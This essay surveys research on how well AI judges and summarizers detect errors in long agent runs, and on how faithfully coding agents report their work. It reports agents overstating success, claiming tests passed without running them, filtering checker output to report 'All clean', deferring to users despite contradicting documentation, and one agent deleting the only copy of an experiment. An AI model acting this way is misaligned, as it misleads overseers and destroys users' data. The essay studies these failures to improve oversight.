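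Signs of an error can appear well after the error itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with labels that people checked and finalized. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 human-labeled failed runs, the root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The automatic tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) was least accurate when the error came in the first fifth of a run. When it picked the wrong step, that step was too late 81% of the time, often because a mistaken plan looked reasonable until its effects appeared.

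Delay matters most to someone who wants to stop an agent before it does damage. A reviewer of finished work has the whole record and may not need to know where an error began. If the totals on page 310 don't balance, the engineer can reject the analysis without tracing the problem to page 212. But someone has to read page 310, and perhaps compare it with a much earlier page, to notice the conflict. If she reads only the summary, the error's traces on later pages may still give the summarizer more than one chance to detect it.

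### Where the premise holds

The premise that an error could be anywhere is most realistic for work in which every part must be right and a wrong part need not conflict with anything else. Long proofs written in ordinary language are like this, and so are laws and contracts, where one clause can overturn the rest even if every other clause is correct. Structural analyses and software are mixed cases, because an engineer can find some errors by checking whether forces balance, and a developer can find some by running the code. But if a structural analysis assumes the wrong kind of soil throughout, all the totals will still agree.

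For surveys, catalogues and conclusions that rest on a large majority of the evidence, a random sample gives the reviewer most of what they need. Sampling can also work for one part of a document but not another. A literature review may draw on 200 studies, so that misreading a few makes no difference, but take its main figure from a single spreadsheet formula. The reviewer can then check a sample of the studies, but somebody has to check the formula itself.

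An omission has no location in the text. If the safety analysis never considers earthquakes, every sentence in its 400 pages can still be true. Omissions were common in the failed agent runs. In Wang and colleagues' annotations, missing or incomplete verification was marked in 44 of 95. Zhao and colleagues separate failures that are visible in an agent's behaviour from those that a reader can recognize only by comparing the work with what the task required. To notice that earthquakes are missing, the engineer or the summarizer needs a list of hazards drawn up independently of the analysis, by someone who thought of earthquakes.

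## How often AI readers find the decisive error

A summarizer can report only the errors it notices. The best measurements of how well AI models detect errors in long work come from records of AI agents, which list each thought, action and result in order. Researchers give such a record to a *judge*, an AI model that assesses another system's work, and ask it where the work first went wrong. They then compare its answer with the one people marked.

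### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues built a test called Traverse from 1,423 agent runs with 44,341 labelled steps. In most runs, agents either fixed bugs in real software or did jobs by typing commands into a computer, which the researchers call computer use. These runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. A smaller group of much shorter runs came from biological data analysis.

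Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led it away from any solution. A reasonable guess that turned out badly did not count.

Six judges each received the task, the full run and this definition, and had to give the number of the first wrong step or say there was none. Like a summarizer, they were not told which runs had failed.

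The best AI judge on software runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the step with the decisive error in 26.8% of the 306 flawed runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 7.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 21.9% and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, where it identified the step in 32.3% of 541 flawed runs. The human annotators didn't always agree on the step, so a few of the judges' wrong answers may be defensible.

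### Telling flawed runs from sound ones

For an engineer who only has to accept or reject an analysis, it may be enough for the judge to notice that something is wrong, even if it doesn't find the exact page. The table counts a run as flagged if the judge named any step as a mistake, even the wrong one. The false-alarm rates, in the columns for sound runs, are calculated from Rahman and colleagues' published figures.

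| Judge | Software: exact first mistake named | Software: flawed runs flagged | Software: sound runs flagged | Computer use: flawed runs flagged | Computer use: sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 82% | 55% | 98% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 66% | 39% | 92% | 72% |
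| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 74% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

The researchers describe judging whether a run is flawed as far easier than finding the step with the decisive error. They measure it with F1, a score that combines the share of flawed runs a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. The best scores were 69.9% on software and 88.2% on computer use. About half of the software runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs were flawed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 67.5% and 85.7%. On software, only GPT-5.5 beat that baseline.

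GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have opposite faults on software runs. One flags more than half of the sound runs, and the other misses two thirds of the flawed ones. Much of the difference is in how readily they flag any run. All six judges flagged flawed software runs at a rate only 15 to 28 percentage points higher than sound ones.

If the engineer's summarizer had GPT-5.5's rates on software runs and reported everything it noticed, a clean summary would lower her risk from 10% to about 4.2%. With Claude's rates, the risk would fall only to 8.4%. On the short biology runs, which were easier, GPT-5.5 flagged 79% of flawed runs and 11% of sound ones. Those rates would lower the risk to about 2.6%, but this estimate is based on only 38 flawed runs.

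### Locating an error and noticing it

These percentages don't directly measure the detection rate used in the argument. The score for exact steps understates detection, because a judge may notice the error but misjudge where it began. Counting every flawed run that was flagged overstates it, since the judge may have objected to something harmless. For GPT-5.5 on software runs, the detection rate is probably between 22% and 82%, a range too wide to show whether it would reach the catch rate of about 61% at which the engineer breaks even.

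One reason judges name the wrong step is that failed runs contain many errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Only one in each run was the critical error, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 22 had no effect on anything that followed. A judge that points to one of these has found a real error, but it should not change the reviewer's decision.

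The system in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps of a run use the results of earlier ones, lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces their effects before picking the decisive one. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place but left the film out of the comparison, so it answered five instead of six. The system correctly identified the comparison as the decisive error, rather than the search or the final answer.

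Across 184 failed runs, the system considered the step that people had marked as the decisive error in 83.2% of cases, but made it its final choice in only 52.7%. This suggests that AI judges notice decisive errors more often than they single them out. However, the 83.2% is not a detection rate, because a long enough list of candidates would always include the right step.

A judge can pick the right step without understanding the error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool in *TrajAudit* picked the correct step in 55.9% of failed coding runs but gave the correct explanation in only 45.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were nearly equal, at 52.0% and 52.9%.

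Where the summarizer locates an error still matters to the engineer, because it determines how long she needs to check an alarm. With GPT-5.5's rates on software runs, the summarizer would report an error in about 57 of every 100 analyses, and only eight of those 57 would contain one. If she could settle each alarm in two hours, she would lose about 20 hours per analysis by relying on the summary, including the damage from missed errors. That is half of what she would lose by reading everything. But if the summarizer pointed to the wrong page so often that every alarm led to a 20-hour full review, she would spend about 12 hours per analysis on summaries and reviews. Errors missed by the summarizer or in her own reviews would waste another 34 hours on average. The total of about 46 hours is more than the 40 she would lose with full review alone.

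### Long runs and early errors

Judges usually do worse as runs get longer. Deng and colleagues' system did best with GLM-5.2, finding the decisive step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. The seven other methods they tested did worse in both groups.

Qi and colleagues also tested judges on 86 failed coding runs that averaged about 120 steps. The best of seven models without special help found the critical step in 17.4% of them, and the researchers' own system found it in 24.4%, a difference of six runs. On 400 customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, the same two approaches found it in 52.5% and 52.8%. The lower scores on the coding runs can't be attributed to length alone, because finding a mistake in code is a different task from finding one in a conversation about a flight booking. People also agreed less with each other about the coding runs.

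Two sets of results go against the trend. The tool in *TrajAudit* scored 46.7% on runs of 53 to 70 steps and 55.0% on runs of 71 or more, although these groups are small because the collection has only 102 runs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, asked 20 models to label each step of 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. The longest runs were customer-service conversations, which averaged about 14 agent steps. The best models identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.6% of them. On research tasks with less than half as many steps, the best result was almost the same, at 65.2%. These scores are higher than those from Traverse partly because they give credit for recognizing sound runs and partly because even the longest of these runs were fairly short.

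Length probably matters less than how much unrelated material a judge must connect to see the error. A wrong sign may be obvious next to the correct formula but very hard to see 200 pages away. None of the tests comes close to that distance. The runs in *TrajAudit* average about 290,000 characters, perhaps a third of the engineer's 400 pages.

The systems in two of these studies themselves use summaries to handle long records. Deng and colleagues' system splits a long run into segments and gives the model one segment in full and summaries of the rest. Qi and colleagues shorten steps more the further they are from the one being inspected. When they cut off part of the history instead, accuracy on the customer-service runs fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, so the summaries help. But if an intermediate summary omits the detail that shows an error, the judge may never see it, which is the same problem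 the engineer has.

Errors near the start of a run are also harder to find than those near the middle. The tool in *TrajAudit* found 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model it used, and 54% to 57% of those near the middle. An agent that starts from a false assumption leaves no visible turning point, because there is no earlier stretch of good work to compare with the bad. When the tool placed an error too late, it was off by an average of 14.5 steps.

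A reviewer can reject an analysis because of a problem that appears late in it, without tracing that problem to its source. But some early mistakes, such as assuming the wrong type of soil, never cause a visible problem later, so a reviewer that relies on such problems will miss them.

### Knowing that something went wrong

The judges in *TrajAudit* and in the tests by Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues knew that every run had failed, so they only had to locate the error. A summarizer must first decide whether there is one. The three tests include no sound runs, so they can't measure false alarms.

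The tool in *TrajAudit* also received the test that the agent's code had failed and the error message. It used them to form a first guess about which part of the work to suspect. Without that guess, its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%. The engineer has no failed test or error message to alert her to a problem before she opens the summary.

The runs were also unusually clear cases. The researchers started with 500 and removed those with ambiguous instructions, those whose tests checked for things the instructions had not mentioned, and those that failed more than one test. Each remaining run therefore has a well-defined answer, which suits a study of where errors begin, but the accuracy is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary collection of failures.

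The judges in Traverse and in the test by Fan and colleagues weren't given the outcome, but they erred in different directions. Most judges in Traverse flagged too many computer-use runs, while the models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely labelled too many steps correct. These models had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that turned up nothing useful, which they often labelled correct. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a summarizer errs on the side of caution just because the same model did so on another kind of work.

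### Whether models can learn to do it

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to judge runs step by step. Scout has 4 billion parameters, while one of the six judges has 397 billion. It first learned to imitate written analyses of 1,904 labelled runs, some flawed and some sound. It then wrote its own analyses and received a reward based on how well they matched the human labels.

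Training can easily produce a judge that never objects, and the researchers designed that reward to prevent this. Let R<sub>c</sub> be the share of correct steps that the model leaves alone and R<sub>i</sub> the share of incorrect steps that it flags. If the reward were the average of the two, a model that called every step correct would score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without finding any errors. Since most steps are correct, it would be hard to improve on that. The researchers instead used the product R<sub>c</sub> × R<sub>i</sub>, which is zero for a model that flags nothing and also for one that flags everything. They combined it with a smaller reward for judging the whole run correctly.

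They report that Scout was better than the much larger judges at locating the first mistake, with no strong bias towards false alarms or missed mistakes, and that this skill carried over to the biology runs, which were not in its training data. They also had Scout choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-use tasks, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 software tasks, Scout reached 78.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 77.4%.

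These gains amount to about five tasks in the first set and three in the second. Choosing among attempts is also easier than approving one, because a judge can prefer the better of two attempts without knowing whether either is sound. The more important result is that training on labelled errors seems to help at all. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their runs, and the share of steps it labelled correctly in the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

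Low scores for general-purpose models therefore don't show that the task is beyond AI. Stronger models may also do better without special training. Rahman and colleagues conclude that scale does not help, but they compared only six models, all of them large. Fan and colleagues tested a wider range, and their results suggest that scale does help. In the Qwen family, the average score for finding the first error rose from 44.4% with 4 billion parameters to 52.0% with 30 billion, and the best commercial model reached 65.8%. Several companies whose models served as judges have since released more capable ones, so the figures for Traverse may understate what the best systems available in October 2026 can do.

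### When the producer reads its own work

The agent that did the work often writes the summary, so it matters whether agents notice their own errors. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to read what agents wrote after their first mistake. In 38.5% of the runs, the agent never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did acknowledge a problem were usually reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

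Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed faults that their own reasoning had missed. Proofs and safety analyses usually have no such tests. The researchers consider these results preliminary. The results cover what agents noticed while working, so an agent that rereads its finished work before summarizing it might notice more.

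### From agent runs to documents

Errors in a long report or proof may be easier to find than errors in an agent's record, because the author has arranged the text to be understood and left out the dead ends and pages of computer output. They may also be harder to find, because the text contains no error messages and a mistaken argument may be as polished as a sound one. The rates measured on agent runs are therefore at best a rough guide to how often a summarizer would find a wrong sign in a 400-page engineering report.

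The first mistake in a run is not always decisive. Rahman and colleagues drew Traverse from a larger collection of 2,518 runs. In 343 of those runs, agents made a mistake but still solved the task. Another 588 failed without any single mistake that the annotators could identify. A document can fail in the same way, for example when a dozen slightly optimistic estimates together make a bridge design too weak.

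The test can also leave out actions that a reviewer would consider decisive. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. In a separate safety audit, an AI judge found 65 unsafe actions across the runs. Human labelers had marked 54% of them as correct steps, so a judge that agreed with every label would have missed more than half.

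## Whether a found error reaches the reviewer

A summarizer that notices a decisive error must still include it in the summary, and the reviewer must then act on it. Coding agents often summarize their own work, and researchers can then compare an agent's closing message with its log of commands and edits.

### What agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with both a usable log and a closing report, they matched each claim in the report to an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The average report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

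Agents didn't necessarily conceal the other ten. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however candid the agent is. A reviewer also doesn't need to know about most of the missing actions, such as opening a file before editing it. A summary conceals something only if it omits an action or result that would change the reviewer's decision. The 9.4% figure can't show how often that happens, because it counts reading a file the same as deleting one.

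Reports covered almost as large a share of the agent's actions in sessions that went badly as in other sessions. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report left out 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, after adjustment for session length and the number of actions and claims. The paper's abstract treats this as no difference, which is slightly too strong, but the difference is too small for a developer to pick out the bad sessions by how little their reports covered.

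A result that matters more to a reviewer concerns the plans agents often state before they start. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, its report resembled what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. Suppose the producer of the engineer's safety analysis planned to check every combination of loads but skipped one. A report that followed the plan would still list them all. The evidence is coarse because the comparison covers only broad types of action, and it doesn't show that agents misstate their results.

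### An AI checker that was too generous

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the claims were true. Simple rules settled 45% of them, for instance by looking for a named file in the log. An AI model judged most of the rest. To test the model, a person judged 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model found support in the log for 66 of these, and the person found support for 36.

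The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, which is not much better than chance, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The failed test is still informative, because the model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted. It flagged 41% of the unsupported claims and 19% of the supported ones. A reviewer who used it to check an agent's reports would have trusted them too much.

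These figures come from one person's judgement of claims that the rules could not settle, so they don't mean that only 36% of all claims were supported. In one rejected claim, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. In another, an agent said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no command to do so. The researchers think the agents may well have believed they had achieved these results.

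### False claims that users caught

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 1,221 passages in SWE-chat that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate reporting. They kept only those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or corrected it. That left 395 claims, 339 of which had records complete enough to classify.

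| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had sent it to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence, though it had not ruled out other causes |
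| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was running and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. In many cases the agent had done real work and then claimed too much for it. A reviewer who checked whether the 225 tests had run would have found that they had, and might then have trusted the rest of the report.

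An agent can falsely report success without knowing of a problem. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. After a restart, the user got the same errors. Only then did the agent discover that its code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, so this was a failure of detection. Neither study of SWE-chat measures the reporting rate, because a log rarely shows what an agent had noticed before it wrote its report.

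Cases like these can't show how common false claims are, since they include only the ones users caught. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each against the records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims. Yang and colleagues present these figures as a description of their sample rather than an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they could not resolve some claims.

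The share of reports that hide a decisive error is probably much lower than 37%, because that figure counts a miscount of pending tasks the same as a fix that never reached its users. Both studies also use the same collection of sessions, about 83% of which come from Anthropic's Claude Code, so they are not independent evidence about agents in general.

### Rates in other settings

In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build or improve AI agents from written orders. The researchers compared the builders' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted claims of completion in six of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and three of 19 on attempts to improve an agent's performance. All nine reports announced success. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so in this small sample those reports were more believable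 than the ones that admitted no problems.

The agents that the builders delivered were less reliable. In a third set of tasks, builders added features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced something, the modified agent reported results that contradicted its own logs or files. One left four of its five required outputs empty in every test and still said its work was complete.

Most of the builders' reports matched their records, but most of the agents they built performed poorly. Wang, Qian and colleagues tested agents built from scratch on cases the builders had not seen, and the best builder's agents averaged 19 points out of 100. Eleven such agents had scored at least 90 on the examples their builder could see but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder's report that its agent passes every visible example can therefore be true even if the agent hardly works.

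Complaints from users show that false reports are a familiar problem outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) drew 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users from 163,487 Reddit posts. Misrepresentation of some kind accounted for 17.3% of these, and false accounts of what the agent had done for 10.3%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often a task ends in a false report, and they leave out false reports that users didn't notice.

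The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of such failures. Users rated false accounts of an agent's actions as among the more serious and harder to notice. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the more serious ones tended to be harder to notice. Each kind had only 14 to 17 ratings, many from people imagining a failure they had never experienced. Mittal and colleagues also asked what people would do about misrepresentation. A common proposal was to check the agent's work by hand, which gives up the time a summary is supposed to save.

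Some evidence points the other way. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut in any of 12 runs. Parikh also looked for final messages that claimed untested code had passed, left out a destructive command, or said almost nothing about the edits. Google's Gemini CLI produced such a message in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

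These results don't necessarily conflict with the 37% figure from Yang and colleagues. Parikh counted a few serious kinds of false report in small, controlled jobs, while Yang and colleagues examined every claim about real projects. Parikh also ran each scenario only three times per combination, so the study could easily have missed a fault that appears in one run in 20.

Whether an agent reports a problem can also depend on what the reviewer has said. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without pointing out the conflict every time, while Claude Code never did in six replies. The software around a model mattered too. Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't mention the conflict in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another program, OpenCode. An engineer who mentions that the building stands on rock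 may therefore get a summary that leaves out the clay recorded in the site survey. Parikh tested agents at work rather than summarizers, but the risk seems similar.

### What developers measure themselves

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Two tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 directly concern reporting. In one, testers looked for cases where the model noticed that the logic behind some figures was doubtful but reported the figures anyway. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was the first of its models never to do this. Because the test concerns problems the model has noticed, it comes closer to measuring the reporting rate than either study of SWE-chat.

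In the other, the testers gave the model a prepared record of coding work and asked it for a summary, without telling it to look for failures. The record contained several failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that had not passed or features that nobody had built. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose them 3.7% of the time. If every failure counted as a decisive error, the catch rate would be about 96%, above the 61% at which the engineer breaks even.

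That number probably won't carry over to her analysis, because a failed test usually leaves an explicit message in the record, while nothing marks the wrong sign on page 212. The result suggests that a model can report nearly all of the failures it can easily see, but it is only weak evidence about how well a model detects errors. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi also concluded from the system card that honesty had improved, "especially agentic honesty", but this is a reading of Anthropic's results rather than a separate measurement.

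OpenAI updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to warn that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to weigh those results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model may recognize when it is being tested. The card also covers cases in which a model reasons about how its answer will be graded. If a summarizer reports failures more readily when it recognizes a test, its test score will overstate how readily it reports them in ordinary use.

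### Using a separate summarizer

A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by having a different system write the summary. Yang and colleagues cite a hypothesis that current training rewards working code and announcements of success, while honest reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. If so, training may push a producer to make its work look finished in its reports. A separate summarizer has no task of its own to declare complete, and its developers can train it to find faults.

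A separate system is not automatically a good checker. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the model that accepted too many claims was a separate reader with access to the log. Yang and colleagues compared two checkers that both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and received the agent's report and the record of its earlier work. They asked one only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, and gave the other, FaithDetector, instructions built around the four kinds of false claim.

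| Checker | False or unsupported claims flagged | Sound claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a plain question | 60% | 4% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% |

FaithDetector caught more false claims and raised fewer false alarms, so it did not do better simply by flagging more claims. The two checkers differed in more than their instructions, and the researchers warn that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors. Still, the comparison suggests that a separate summarizer's performance depends heavily on how people set it up.

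Both checkers looked for false statements in a report. If the producer assumed the wrong kind of soil and the report never mentioned that assumption, the engineer could have every claim checked and still not learn of the error. To find such an error, a summarizer has to read the analysis itself, and it may overlook the same kinds of error as the producer.

A separate summarizer may also depend on the producer's account without any sign that it does. One agent in SWE-chat ran a program that checks code for faults but kept only the lines of its output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied", and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A careful summarizer could have pointed out that the line showed only that the check had run, but it could not have reported any warnings the agent had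 filtered out, because they were not in the record.

The same can happen when several agents share a job. The lead agent often receives only short summaries from the others, so a false claim by one of them may look like an established fact by the time a summarizer reads the record. The engineer would be safer if her summarizer could rerun the calculations, or at least read their complete output, instead of relying on what the producer chose to keep.

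### What the reviewer does with the summary

A clearly reported error has no effect until the reviewer acts on it. The engineer's calculation assumed that she judges every reported error correctly. If she acted on only nine out of ten real ones, a catch rate of 60% would effectively drop to 54% at most, and relying on the summary would waste about six more hours per analysis.

Web-agent experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this assumption is too optimistic. In their first study, 12 people asked an agent to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. For six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed. Another user saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

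The second study compared three ways of condensing an agent's log. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each display came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A summary that describes a sensible series of steps may reassure a reviewer even when one of the steps went wrong.

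In the final study, an overview of the task's requirements saved some time but barely improved accuracy. The researchers measured its effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect on the time participants took was −0.65 when they correctly rejected a wrong answer and −0.29 across all answers. The effect was 0.18 on overall accuracy and 0.85 on participants' confidence when they accepted a wrong answer.

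The overview helped participants reach some decisions sooner and slightly improved their accuracy, but it did not help them catch more errors. Participants made 48 judgements with the overview and 48 without it, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers without the overview and none with it.

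The study had only 12 participants, all employees of one large technology company, so it supports very little beyond a description of how they performed. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the overview could have made people noticeably worse or much better at judging answers. The interval for the gain in speed on correctly rejected answers also includes zero. The interval for confidence starts just above zero, at 0.01, but it is based on 11 missed errors in each condition, and the calculation treats those judgements as independent even though some may have come from the same person. The rise in confidence is a good reason to test whether summaries make reviewers overconfident, but establishing that they do would take a much larger study.

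## What it takes to trust a summarizer

To estimate the residual risk, somebody has to fully read some of the analyses with clean summaries. This can take much less work than reading every analysis, which someone would have to do without a summarizer. People can test the summarizer on a sample, and the result covers later analyses of the same kind.

How much time the test saves depends on the number of analyses. Suppose the test takes 6,000 hours and a full review of one analysis takes 20. An engineer who receives ten analyses a year could read them all in 200 hours, so it would take about 30 years to make up the time spent on the test. For a company with 10,000 analyses, the test adds 36 minutes to each. Small firms could share a test if their analyses are similar enough.

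### The price of a clean record

The most direct test is to take a random sample of analyses with clean summaries, review each one in full, and count the decisive errors. This measures the residual risk, so the engineer doesn't need to know how often the producer errs or how many errors the summarizer catches.

Suppose she wants to claim that fewer than 1% of these analyses contain a decisive error. If the true share were exactly 1%, each analysis in the sample would have a 99% chance of being sound, and k of them would all be sound with probability 0.99<sup>k</sup>. This falls below 5% when k reaches 299. If reviewers read 299 analyses and find no errors, she can therefore make her claim with 95% confidence. For any limit u, the number of error-free reviews she needs is

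k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − u)

or roughly 3/u when u is small. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same rule to work out how much checking it takes to justify no longer checking an AI system's work.

At 20 hours each, 299 reviews take 5,980 hours. Relying on the summary saves a little over 19 hours per analysis, so the company recovers that time after about 310 further analyses. If the engineer still reads every analysis in full, the test adds almost no work. She should finish each review before opening the summary, because a summary that reports no problems might make her read less carefully. She then notes whether the summary missed anything she found.

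A less demanding claim requires fewer reviews. The first two limits in the table come from the engineer's example, where an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Claim about analyses with clean summaries | Error-free reviews needed | Hours | Chance of passing if the true share is 0.5% | Reviews needed if reviewers find 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.4%: relying on the summary wastes no more time than full review | 67 | 1,340 | 71% | 84 |
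| Below 2.2%: no riskier than full review | 137 | 2,740 | 50% | 171 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 22% | 373 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | almost none | 3,744 |

The test for the 1% claim rejects many summarizers whose true residual risk is below 1%. One with a risk of 0.5% catches about 96% of decisive errors but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 reviews without an error. To pass nine times out of ten, a summarizer could let through only about one error in every 2,800 clean summaries. The engineer could support the same claim by reading 473 analyses and allowing one error. The summarizer with a risk of 0.5% would then pass 32% of the time, but the test would take another 3,480 hours.

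If reviewers find only 80% of errors, 299 reviews that find no errors show that the share is below 1.25%, not 1%. The errors in this sample have already escaped the summarizer, so they may be unusually hard to find. If reviewers notice only half of them, the engineer needs 598 such reviews to support the 1% claim. If reviewers never notice the kind of error that remains, no review will find one, and reading more analyses won't help.

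The sample must also resemble the work she will later accept. Three hundred analyses of similar warehouses, all on the same ground, provide much less evidence than 300 analyses of the varied buildings her firm designs.

### Planted errors

Most of these reviews reveal little about the summarizer, because nine analyses in ten have no decisive error for it to miss. Planting an error in a sound analysis and checking whether the summary reports it takes much less work. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted errors because natural ones are hard to control, and so that each flawed piece of reasoning would contain exactly one error in a known place.

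If the producer makes a decisive error in one analysis in ten, the summarizer must catch about 91% of those errors to bring the residual risk down to 1%. If it reports all 34 of 34 planted errors, the engineer can claim that catch rate with 95% confidence. If each error takes two hours to devise, insert and check, the test takes 68 hours instead of 5,980. But the result applies only to errors about as hard to find as the planted ones.

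Natural errors seem harder to catch than planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models whether short pieces of hardware code matched their specifications. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug, which an AI system had made while writing the code, and one with a planted bug, which changed a single operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both conditions, 22% and 21%. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is visible in one place, while a real bug sits in code that an AI system wrote to look right.

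This is good evidence because the designs were the same in both conditions. If the engineer's summarizer also misses natural errors three times as often as planted ones, a 91% catch rate on planted errors would mean about 74% on natural ones, and the residual risk would be about 3% instead of 1%.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found a much larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. The best of five AI code reviewers had an F1 score of 0.847 on changes with planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with five for the planted ones. The researchers had no human list of the real bugs, so they counted every passage developers changed while fixing a bug as part of the bug. On another collection of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make, the same model scored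 0.364, so poor labels may account for much of the drop. One of the researchers works for a company that sells AI code review.

Planted errors are hard to make realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 84% of faulty programs written by AI for students' work. Yet the AI's errors were mostly a single wrong condition or boundary, while the students' errors were more varied and harder to classify. An engineer could find every planted error plausible and still have a test that is too easy.

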